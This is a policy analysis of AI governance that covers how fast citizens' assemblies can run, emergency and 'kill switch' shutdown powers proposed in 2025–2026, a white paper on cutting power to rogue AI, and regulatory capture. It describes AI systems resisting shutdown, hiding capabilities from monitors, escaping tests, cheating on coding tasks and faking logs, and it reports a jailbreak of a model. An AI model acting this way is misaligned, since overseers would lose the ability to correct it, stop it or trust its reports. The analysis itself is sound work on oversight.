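*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019), which draws on many experiments, found that people's acceptance of a decision depends far more on whether they like the outcome than on whether the procedure was fair. Many of the 48% who backed a pause in Politico's poll would therefore probably accept one however the government imposed it. But they would be approving the pause, not the power used to impose it, and they might object strongly if a later president used that power to speed AI up.

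## Deliberation in practice: how fast it can run

Step 5 of the urgency argument is that no inclusive process would be fast enough. Citizens' assemblies are a good test because governments have run many of them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tracked 716 assemblies, juries and similar processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023. More than 80,000 randomly selected people took part.

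The OECD calculated how long deliberative processes take for an earlier report. Participants met for an average of 3.7 full days, spread over 6.6 weeks. About half of the processes needed at least 12 weeks of preparation before the first meeting, and nearly all needed at least five.

Twelve weeks of preparation and 6.6 weeks of meetings take a little over four months. A citizens' jury, the most common format, meets over five weeks on average, so with five weeks of preparation it could finish in ten. In the earlier model, where deliberation raises the chance of picking the right measure from 0.6 to 0.7, the four-month process is worth the delay if the monthly risk of irreversible harm is below about 3.5%, and the ten-week jury is worth it if the risk is below about 6.5%. A 50% chance of superintelligence within a year is equivalent to 5.6% a month, so the jury would be worth the delay even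 if superintelligence always led to a disaster that an early measure could have averted. These estimates exclude the time needed to turn recommendations into an order or a law.

Organisers could do much of the preparation in advance. A government that kept a panel of randomly chosen citizens on call, with speakers and briefing papers ready, could probably convene it within days. The meetings are harder to shorten. The OECD recommends at least four full days in person, so that people have time to learn, weigh evidence and write recommendations together. That is too long to wait during a break-in already under way, but much shorter than the 180 days the RAISE Act took to get from New York's legislature to the governor.

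### What eight exercises led to

Speed is only useful if somebody acts on the result. The figures for the companies' exercises below come mainly from Landemore.

| Exercise | People | Length and known cost | Did they discuss it with each other? | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's assembly, on abortion (2016–2017) | 99 citizens and a chair | Five weekends in five months | Yes | Proposal to lift a near-total ban | Referendum in May 2018, law that December |
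| French climate convention (2019–2020) | 150 | Seven weekends in about nine months; budget about €5.4 million | Yes | 149 proposals | Partly adopted in a 2021 law |
| Belgian panel on AI (2024) | 60 | Three weekends | Yes | A vision for AI in the EU | Advisory |
| Taiwan's online assembly (2024) | 447 | One day | Yes | Measures against scam advertisements | Anti-fraud law within four months |
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality (2022) | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Small online groups | Yes | Considered opinions | Advisory |
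| Meta's two forums on generative AI (2023, 2024) | Over 1,000 each | Small online groups | Yes | Opinions on chatbots | Advisory |
| Public-input constitution, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Online voting | No | Principles and a test model | One principle added for Claude 3 |
| Anthropic's AI-led interviews (2025) | Nearly 81,000 in 159 countries | One week | No | Answers about uses and hopes | No decision depended on them |

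Ireland's assembly is the best-known success. Its members discussed abortion from November 2016 to April 2017, voters approved a constitutional change 13 months later, and the law passed seven months after that. The citizens' part took five of the 25 months, and a parliamentary committee, the drafting and the referendum campaign took up most of the rest. Irish governments have also shelved recommendations, including an earlier convention's proposal to lower the voting age.

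The French government gave its convention the broader task of proposing how to cut emissions by 40% by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", as the OECD puts it. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the members' proposals "without filter", but he rejected three outright, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. The convention influenced France's Climate Act, but when its members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

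The Belgian panel first met in February 2024, about two months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Its members could describe what they wanted from AI, but they had little chance of changing the law that mattered most. The panel took three weekends, which could easily have been scheduled during the nearly three years of negotiation.

Taiwan's assembly is the strongest evidence against step 5. Fraudulent advertisements were using deepfakes, convincing fake videos of real people. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, recounts that the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about them. It then picked 447 people who together resembled the population, and they met online in groups of ten. An idea went forward only if its proposer convinced the other nine. Language models combined the groups' proposals, which Tang estimates would have taken human facilitators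 a week. Tang says that 85% of the members agreed with the resulting package and the other 15% could live with it. Tang also reports that several parties supported it in the legislature and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

These figures come from the person who ran the exercise. The fall in fake advertisements is better evidence that the law worked than that deliberation did, and few legislators would have opposed a law against scams anyway. But the case shows that a government can recruit a cross-section of the public, let them argue, and pass a law within months. Tang says the ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk. One day may not be enough, though, for a question on which people disagree deeply, such as whether anyone should build superintelligence.

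Politicians have reasons to avoid assemblies even when there is time to hold them. In *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave*, Matt Ryan calls them "a risky business" for politicians and discusses South Australia, which held citizens' juries from 2013 to 2016 on subjects from cycling safety to nuclear waste. In 2016, two thirds of one jury rejected storing other countries' nuclear waste, a plan the state's premier had hoped to pursue. A government that expects a similar answer about AI may say there is no time to hold an assembly.

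### Asking a million people a question

Consultation can be much faster than deliberation. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews took a week because an AI interviewer could talk to thousands of people at once, in 70 languages. But each person spoke only to the interviewer and never had to answer someone who disagreed. The participants in the 2023 constitution exercise voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own, but they didn't discuss them either. (A constitution, in this sense, is a document of principles that a company trains its AI model to follow.)

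Still, Landemore reports that a model trained on the public's principles from that exercise was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own. But Anthropic's staff decided how to merge the public's statements and turn them into principles, and the company was free to ignore the result. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that a small internal team had written with some outside experts and input from the model itself.

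Some methods fall in between. In a dispute over ride-hailing in Taiwan, an online consultation called vTaiwan found nine widely supported points within three weeks, according to Tang. One was to allow higher fares at busy times but forbid drivers to undercut metered taxis at quiet times. The government based its new rules on these points. Participants did not have to agree about ride-hailing in general, which probably made the consultation quicker than a debate about principles.

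The more people take part, the more the result depends on the summary of their comments. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary could put their concern under a general heading or omit it. A system that processed 50,000 responses in 48 hours might produce a tidy report, but nobody would have had time to reflect on it. Weinberg wants organisers to show participants how the system classified their comments and let them object, and notes that no international standard exists for such tools. This check would take extra days, but without it officials could present a faulty summary as what the public wants.

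Using AI models to simulate citizens instead of involving real people would be even faster. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise such simulations for replacing real participation with an algorithm's representation of it. Even if its predictions were accurate, a simulation would be a shortcut in the strict sense.

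### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's August 2026 plan tries to get both speed and depth by running several processes at different paces. With a few years to spare, Landemore would choose mostly in-person deliberation around the world and then a global assembly, as Landemore (2023) had proposed with Andrew Sorota and Tang. Because there may not be that much time, the plan has three tiers:

1. AI models consult hundreds of millions of people and draft, within months, a short statement of what they want AI to do and never do. The results also come out by region, so that real disagreements remain visible.
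2. People deliberate with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace the draft.
3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global citizens' assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

If time runs out early, there is at least a draft; otherwise, the slower tiers take over. The consultation would use the AI companies' own products because nobody else can reach so many people. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026.

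One of Landemore's reservations about this plan is that the people consulted might not represent humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. Landemore answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the documents. This is a fair defence of a first draft that people can revise, but a weak defence of one used to justify an irreversible decision.

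Even a billion respondents can be unrepresentative. Suppose a quarter of adults use these products, and 60% of them want AI to advance faster, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall support is then 45%, but a survey of users will find 60% whether a thousand or a billion of them answer. The leading American chatbots also aren't officially available in mainland China, so the consultation would miss most of the people in one of the two countries that matter most to the race, unless Chinese companies joined in, as Landemore asks them to.

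The models that summarise the answers may themselves be biased. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent, and some gave more secular or individualistic answers than any society. It would also be hard to trace how a model had turned millions of answers into a text. Using several models that debate each other would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all. Landemore therefore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly, so that the technology companies that began the process don't end up owning it.

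Until then, the companies would have a lot of control over the agenda. They could ask what people want from AI and leave out whether the companies should be building it. Meta, for example, asked its forums about chatbots' transparency and data retention, which are worthwhile questions but don't threaten its business. An outside body would have to write the questions before the consultation began, and nobody has yet given one that job. Secrecy is less of an obstacle, since people can say what AI is for without seeing confidential test results.

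The hardest problem is getting people to follow the final text. Landemore expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gains weight as governments and campaigners invoke it. The UN adopted that declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law came into force in 1976. The plan could produce a text quickly, but it has no quick way to make anyone obey it. It responds better to the economists who left the public out than to an official who has only days to decide, because a statement about what AI is for could not settle whether one lab should stop a training run this week.

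### An assembly on the pace of AI

A month later, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed giving a citizens' assembly a role in that narrower question. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments.

Landemore and Tang start from the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter chases it only for fear that someone else will leave first. For Landemore and Tang, the stag is AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a lab or country gets by racing ahead. Katzke and Futerman's trust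 dilemma has the same structure, but with only two players.

Suppose the stag is worth S to each hunter and a hare H, and a hunter who waits in vain gets nothing. If there are k others, each with an independent probability p of staying, it is worth waiting when

p^k × S > H

If S is 10 and H is 2, a single partner need only be more than 20% likely to stay. With five partners, each must be about 72% likely to stay, because one defection ruins the hunt. Landemore and Tang describe one such game among American labs, inside another between the American and Chinese governments. American labs and officials resist binding rules, arguing that China would win, so mistrust between the two governments also makes it harder for the labs to trust each other.

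Players in a stag hunt need assurance more than punishment. According to Landemore and Tang, that assurance requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. But evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly with no stake in the race could be a more credible witness.

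This seems right about who should set the thresholds. But ordinary citizens couldn't verify a lab's compliance themselves, so they would still depend on technical inspectors, and the important choice would be who appoints those inspectors. The assembly's composition might also cause trouble. If an assembly of a hundred matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. American officials might not accept its judgement on American companies, and members from China might not be free to criticise their own government.

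The proposal also needs governments that prefer the stag, a shared slowdown, to winning the race. According to Hendrix, Trump rejected a slowdown that September, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins." If a president values winning more than a shared slowdown, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no witness will change the outcome. If the remark mainly reflects fear that China won't slow down, verification could help. An assembly might still influence voters in a democracy, but that would be slower than assuring the governments directly.

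Secrecy also makes verification harder. Inspectors would see trade secrets and possibly dangerous capabilities, and neither government would want the details to reach members from a rival country. The inspectors could report only whether each lab had stayed within the agreed limits. Members would then have to trust the inspectors for most of their information, which raises a milder version of Lafont's objection to citizens deferring blindly.

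### Before and after an emergency

Citizens can have some control over an urgent decision without making it themselves. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* separates four jobs. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because that takes specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. Officials handle the emergency response within limits that citizens helped set beforehand. Afterwards, an assembly reviews whether the officials acted legitimately.

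For example, an assembly might recommend letting officials halt a training run for two weeks once an independent evaluator has confirmed a dangerous result, but forbidding them to read users' private conversations to look for other risks. When a lab reports such a result, officials can act that night. This rule is the "authority granted in advance" that step 5 has to rule out. It resembles Ackerman's scheme, with citizens involved both before and after officials act.

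Deliberation still has to happen before the emergency. A typical assembly followed by a legislature as quick as New York's would take about seven and a half months, which is too long if a dangerous capability is six months away. A legislature could instead pass a temporary power first and convene the assembly while that power is in force. On Ackerman's timetable, a typical assembly would report just as legislators faced the vote that requires a 70% majority, so its recommendations could affect whether they renewed the power and on what terms.

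Governments could ignore those recommendations, as France's partly did. Tang (2026) wants governments to commit in advance to what they will do with people's input, and to rule out some actions, such as mass censorship, even if a popular vote demands them. A statute could require the government to adopt each recommendation or explain its refusal within a fixed time. Taiwan already does something similar for petitions, with a ministry replying to any proposal that gets 5,000 signatures on a government website.

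*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a plan that gives citizens more leverage. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and the federal government would buy only models that follow one of them. Labs could refuse, but would lose the contracts. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could call the members back if a new capability made a constitution inadequate. Because the members would already be recruited and trained, they could meet far sooner than a new assembly, and they might also serve as the panel that reviews emergency orders.

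A randomly selected council on AI would be more exposed to agenda control than its selection method suggests. Experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, and many of the proposed constitutions would come from the labs. Members of the public could propose one only with 100,000 signatures. Cambridge's residents dealt with a similar problem in 1976 by hearing scientists from both sides, and the council's members could reasonably insist on choosing some of the witnesses themselves.

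Officials have their own advisers too. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI in "backroom meetings". An assembly reviewing an emergency order would need to know who had lobbied for it and what the tests had found, and both records could contain secrets. Members could judge much of the case without learning the most dangerous details, such as how to make a virus. They could still check whether an evaluator confirmed the result, whether the halt ended on time and whether a competitor asked for it. To check the rest, a few members could read the secret files, under the same penalties for disclosure as officials, and tell the others whether the public explanation was honest.

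## AI shutdown powers and emergency proposals of 2025 and 2026

A citizens' assembly can review an emergency order only if some official has legal authority to issue one. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law designed for shutting down a dangerous AI system. But the Trump administration had used some older executive powers on AI. It used them in 2025 to speed up the supply of electricity for data centres and in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Several politicians had also proposed new powers written for AI.

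### What the executive can already do

Only a president can invoke the National Emergencies Act of 1976, so Sanders could not. The Act doesn't define an emergency or require proof that one exists. A president only has to publish the declaration, inform Congress and name the statutes it activates. Well over a hundred emergency powers are scattered across many laws, but it is doubtful that any would let a president halt an American company's training run. The broadest, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it fits warnings about China better than warnings about an American lab.

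A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Presidents have renewed the first one, which Jimmy Carter issued over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, for more than 45 years. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. Trump did so in 2019 after both chambers voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border, and the House failed to override the veto. In practice, 34 senators can keep an emergency going for as long as the president wants it. Under Ackerman's scheme, 21 members out of 100 could end one after about six months.

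Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, saying that the country's energy supply was inadequate and that demand from new technology would make the shortage worse. The next day, at the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, he promised to use emergency declarations to help the builders get electricity. That April the Interior Department used the emergency to shorten environmental reviews of many energy projects from what had often been a year or two to 14 days, or 28 for the most complex projects. The Energy Department also ordered old coal plants to stay open for 90 days at a time, partly because of demand from data centres, under a separate electricity law that lets the energy secretary decide when there is an emergency.

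In February 2025 the Senate voted 52–47 against ending the energy emergency, and in May fifteen states sued, arguing that there was no emergency. The declaration is a clear case of urgency being used to speed AI up. No particular event triggered it, and the president who declared the emergency also controls the agencies that use it. The emergency probably saved less time than the agencies' shortened reviews suggest, because buyers of new gas turbines were already waiting years for delivery.

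The government has come closest to shutting down an AI model by using trade law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and could get the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The department put export controls on Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

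Officials can therefore act quickly against an AI company, even in an administration that generally opposes regulating AI. But export law was poorly suited to this. Congress wrote it to control what foreigners can get, so it has no procedure for weighing the harm to Americans who lose a service, and it exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agencies. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited the department's "awkward" use of this law as a reason to write a better one in his office's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

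### The Lieu–Moran off switch

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Companies that offer these systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year would have to be able to cut off users, suspend a system and shut it down.

The secretary of homeland security could order a company to do any of these things after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The sponsor's text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

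- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something nobody intended, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The secretary would have to report to Congress, but the order would not need a vote. It would have no end date, so it could last until the secretary lifted it or a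 court struck it down.

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill specifies who would use them and much of what they would shut off. It also calls for officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether users could fall back on an earlier version of the model.

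It is less clear when the secretary could issue an emergency order. Read literally, the conditions would cover an agent that cheats on a customer's programming task, a very common fault, because the agent is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The order would have to be proportionate, so a court would probably reject a full shutdown over one bad piece of code. But a secretary who wanted to punish a particular company could soon find a pretext for an order.

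The definition may also be too narrow. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped meeting that definition when the agents got out. Even so, the bill applies only to systems a company offers to others, and this model was unreleased. Fable 5 doesn't fit well either, because researchers had found a weakness that people might exploit, and the model hadn't escaped anyone's control. The emergency power might therefore not have covered either of the incidents that Lieu's office cited in support of the bill. The sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI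 disclosed its part in the breach, which may explain the poor fit.

Two other gaps concern speed and enforcement. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the secretary might not learn of an emergency for two weeks. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Fines that large would ruin a company near the $500 million threshold, but one that earned far more from a model could afford to pay them while it fought the order. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, though that would take time.

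The power is also optional, because the secretary "may" give an order but doesn't have to. According to Kornbluh, Trump told an audience in China that the US opposes "anything to control" AI. A secretary who agreed could decline to act. To guard against that, a law could automatically impose a short halt once an independent evaluator confirms a dangerous result, and let officials lift it early if they publish their reasons.

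At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus.

### California's plan against the checklist

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. After the rogue AI incidents of summer 2026, he revived parts of the bill in an executive order, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He named a group of experts on 23 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), and their report came out on 18 November.

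The four advisers were Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a political philosopher; Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar; and Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer. This small group of experts helped produce a plan in eight weeks, somewhat faster than the ten weeks a citizens' jury might need. But the group only advised, and the state legislature will have to turn the plan into law. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

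The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists three main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Companies would have to develop verified ways of shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. Set against the seven safeguards that the theories of emergency power suggest, the announced plan looks like this:

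1. *Defined trigger.* The state could act in "an emergency", which the recommendations leave undefined. They would at least give officials evidence sooner. Under SB 53, according to the California State Assembly, companies have 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours to report an imminent threat. The plan would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour rule, as Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) explains. The legislature could use the independent testers' results as a trigger, because people outside the government could check them.
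2. *Separate declarer and user.* The same state government would apparently declare the emergency and give the order. No company would decide whether its rivals had to stop, which is an improvement on pacing agreements among the labs. The agency that wrote the report consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services, which could declare the emergency while another body gave the orders.
3. *Narrow scope.* The shutdown power is fairly narrow, and Newsweek describes a system of several layers of intervention, so officials wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and switching everything off. The power to cap self-improvement is much broader. It could restrict research at several companies for years without any incident at all.
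4. *Expiry.* Newsom announced no end date for either power. A shutdown order could lapse after a week or two unless the legislature extended it. A cap would need to last longer, so it would be better for the legislature to vote on it before it started.
5. *Court review.* The announced recommendations set no timetable for this. If a judge has to approve an order first, the state may lose the hours that the power is meant to save. If a company has to wait two months for a hearing, a mistaken order could cost it many of its customers. Letting the order take effect at once and requiring a hearing within days would avoid the worst of both.
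6. *Public record.* Incident reports, independent testing and more openness about automated AI research would all produce evidence. The legislature would have to decide how much of it the public could see. Lieu and Moran's bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, which would make it hard for anybody else to judge an order.
7. *Later accounting.* Companies already face some scrutiny after the event. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in the same week as the report, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. The announcement includes no comparable inquiry into officials who order a mistaken shutdown or fail to order a necessary one.

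California has done more to give officials good information than to limit what they do with it. It is reasonable for a report to start with information, since a legislature can still add an expiry date and a court timetable, though this would be easier now than after the first order is issued.

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published through the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) fears that concern about catastrophic AI risks will make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". This warning applies most to the cap on self-improvement, and less to Lieu and Moran's bill, under which something must already have happened. The energy emergency suggests that the worry is justified, though officials used it to build faster and not to prevent a catastrophe.

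People who expect an irreversible disaster won't want to wait for an emergency, but they could compromise with Frazier by treating the cap as ordinary regulation, with public hearings, published limits and a legislative vote. Recursive self-improvement takes months, so a legislature has time for these steps, which it wouldn't have during a break-in.

### A ban, and a deadline for experts

Members of Congress would hear the evidence and vote on the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, and a later Congress could repeal the law. The bill would need no emergency power, so no official would have to certify that a threat exists.

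The pause could last a long time, because a new federal department would first have to write the safety rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its first major mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law passed. At that rate, a pause that began in early 2027 would last until the second half of 2029. Officials who liked the pause would also have little reason to hurry. A fixed end date, with a vote on any extension, would make Congress responsible for the length of the pause.

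The bill is still in the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Gioino, Sanders is due to chair the health, education and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI but doesn't control the bill. Even if both chambers passed it in 2027, they would probably need two thirds of the votes to overcome a veto by Trump.

Senator Mark Kelly's framework gives experts a narrower job. Kornbluh explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already use a similar system of biosafety levels. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish the standards. Elected politicians would choose the dangers and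 the deadline and leave the technical details to experts, without anyone having to declare an emergency.

Six months is ambitious, since the European standards bodies took 41 months to publish their first standard for the AI Act. Kornbluh proposes that a default rule take effect automatically when a deadline is missed, as in American law on hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste going into landfills, and made dumping untreated waste illegal if the agency was late. The agency finished the last big group of standards in May 1990, right at the deadline.

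A default changes who gains from delay. If nothing happens when an agency is late, a company that dislikes the coming rules can lobby for more meetings and studies. If the law forbids releasing the most powerful models until the standards exist, the same company will want those standards finished on time. But agencies might rush out poor standards, or Congress might postpone the default just before it takes effect, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

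Kornbluh also has a legal reason for wanting detailed statutes. The Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of vague laws. An AI agency with a broad mandate and no specific duties would therefore be easy for a president to redirect or a company to defeat in court. Specific duties would help because citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce them, and Kornbluh recommends allowing such suits. Congress would still have to pass a law to do this, and a default can't speed up that vote.

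| | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | President | None specified | One year, renewable without limit | Congress can end it, subject to a veto | In force |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Secretary of homeland security | A listed incident has occurred | No end date | Petition within 48 hours, appeal to a court within 60 days | In a House committee |
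| California plan | State officials | "Emergency" not yet defined | No end date announced | No court timetable announced | Recommendations |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress | Whatever persuades a majority | Permanent ban; pause until safety rules exist | Ordinary lawsuits, repeal | In a Senate committee; due back in January |
| Kelly's framework | Expert agencies, under a statute | Hazard levels defined in advance | Standards due in six months | Depends on the final statute | Proposal |

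### Pulling the plug

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), found that neither federal nor state officials had a quick, lawful way to cut an AI's electricity if the US government concluded that the AI had escaped control.

They describe cutting the power as the last of six steps. The first five are monitoring the system, disconnecting it and revoking its passwords, having the developer shut down the model, having the data centre shut down the machines, and forcing internet providers to cut the site off. Any of these can fail. The agent may have made itself accounts nobody knows about, or copies may be running on computers the developer doesn't control. Even cutting the power may not work, because data centres have backup generators, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

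Colgan and colleagues focus on emergencies short of the end of civilisation, since officials facing that might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading lab's model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. The lab has no control over this copy of its model. If the firm doesn't act voluntarily, the realistic way to stop the agent is through the courts, which takes time.

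Lieu and Moran's bill might not help much here. The mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from the system, so the secretary couldn't give it an order. The lab is large enough, but it couldn't carry out an order.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This is slightly unfair to Lieu and Moran, who would require companies to have a working shutdown switch. California's report, published three weeks later, would also require companies to verify that the switch works. But the developer would control most of these switches, and the harder cases start when the developer has lost control of the system.

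This is a problem for the urgency argument, because the smaller body needs time to carry out its decision as well as to make it. If investigators need three weeks to find the machines and the agent does its damage in two, a president with unlimited authority would be too late, just as Congress would. Dropping deliberation would not help in that case, but preparation could. The government could require data centres to keep records of who is running large AI systems on their machines, agree with operators on how to switch off backup power safely, and draft court orders that a judge could sign the same night. Some agents might still copy themselves to other computers faster than anyone could find them, and Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown would probably fail against those.

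## Lobbying and market evidence: do incumbents gain?

A government that wants to restrain AI quickly has to rely on the leading companies for much of its information and most of the controls over AI systems. Critics conclude that urgency mainly helps these incumbents. They fear regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Under this definition, lobbying for a good law isn't capture, and neither is lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one.

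A company can also profit from a danger it didn't invent. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, and the bootleggers wanted their legal competitors closed. In the usual application to AI, worried researchers are the Baptists and the leading labs are the bootleggers. But the bootleggers' profits didn't mean the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. The pattern also fits the race with China, in which officials who sincerely fear losing argue for fewer rules and AI companies benefit.

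Urgency could entrench the incumbents in four ways:

1. Complying with a new rule costs a small company a larger share of its income.
2. Only a few firms know enough to write the rules, so they write rules that suit them.
3. A licence, or a single state-backed project, shuts everyone else out.
4. Legislators in a hurry use whatever text somebody has ready.

Only the fourth requires haste. The other three can happen under a law that took ten years to pass, in which case the complaint is about regulation rather than urgency.

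### Size thresholds and the state laws

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden on companies with less revenue. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, 1% for one that takes in $500 million and 50% for one that takes in $10 million. A size threshold removes the burden on the smallest company, and all three main state bills on frontier AI had one.

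| Bill | Main duties apply to | Support from industry | Opposition from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Models that took over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers with such models (no minimum cost) and revenue above $500 million | Anthropic | Trade groups; OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead |
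| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same, after amendment | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had softened it | Trade groups, investors |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though they would have been obvious winners from a law that kept small rivals out. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the theory of regulatory capture better. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic said the requirements would formalise what it and many other leading labs already did, such as publishing a safety framework. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it pays little to comply while its competitors have to catch up. Under SB 53, however, those competitors would also be large, because small ones are exempt.

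The exemption leaves a safety gap. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a very dangerous model while falling outside the RAISE Act and having only lighter duties under SB 53. Legislators could close this gap by counting spending as well as revenue, but they would then be regulating some of the challengers.

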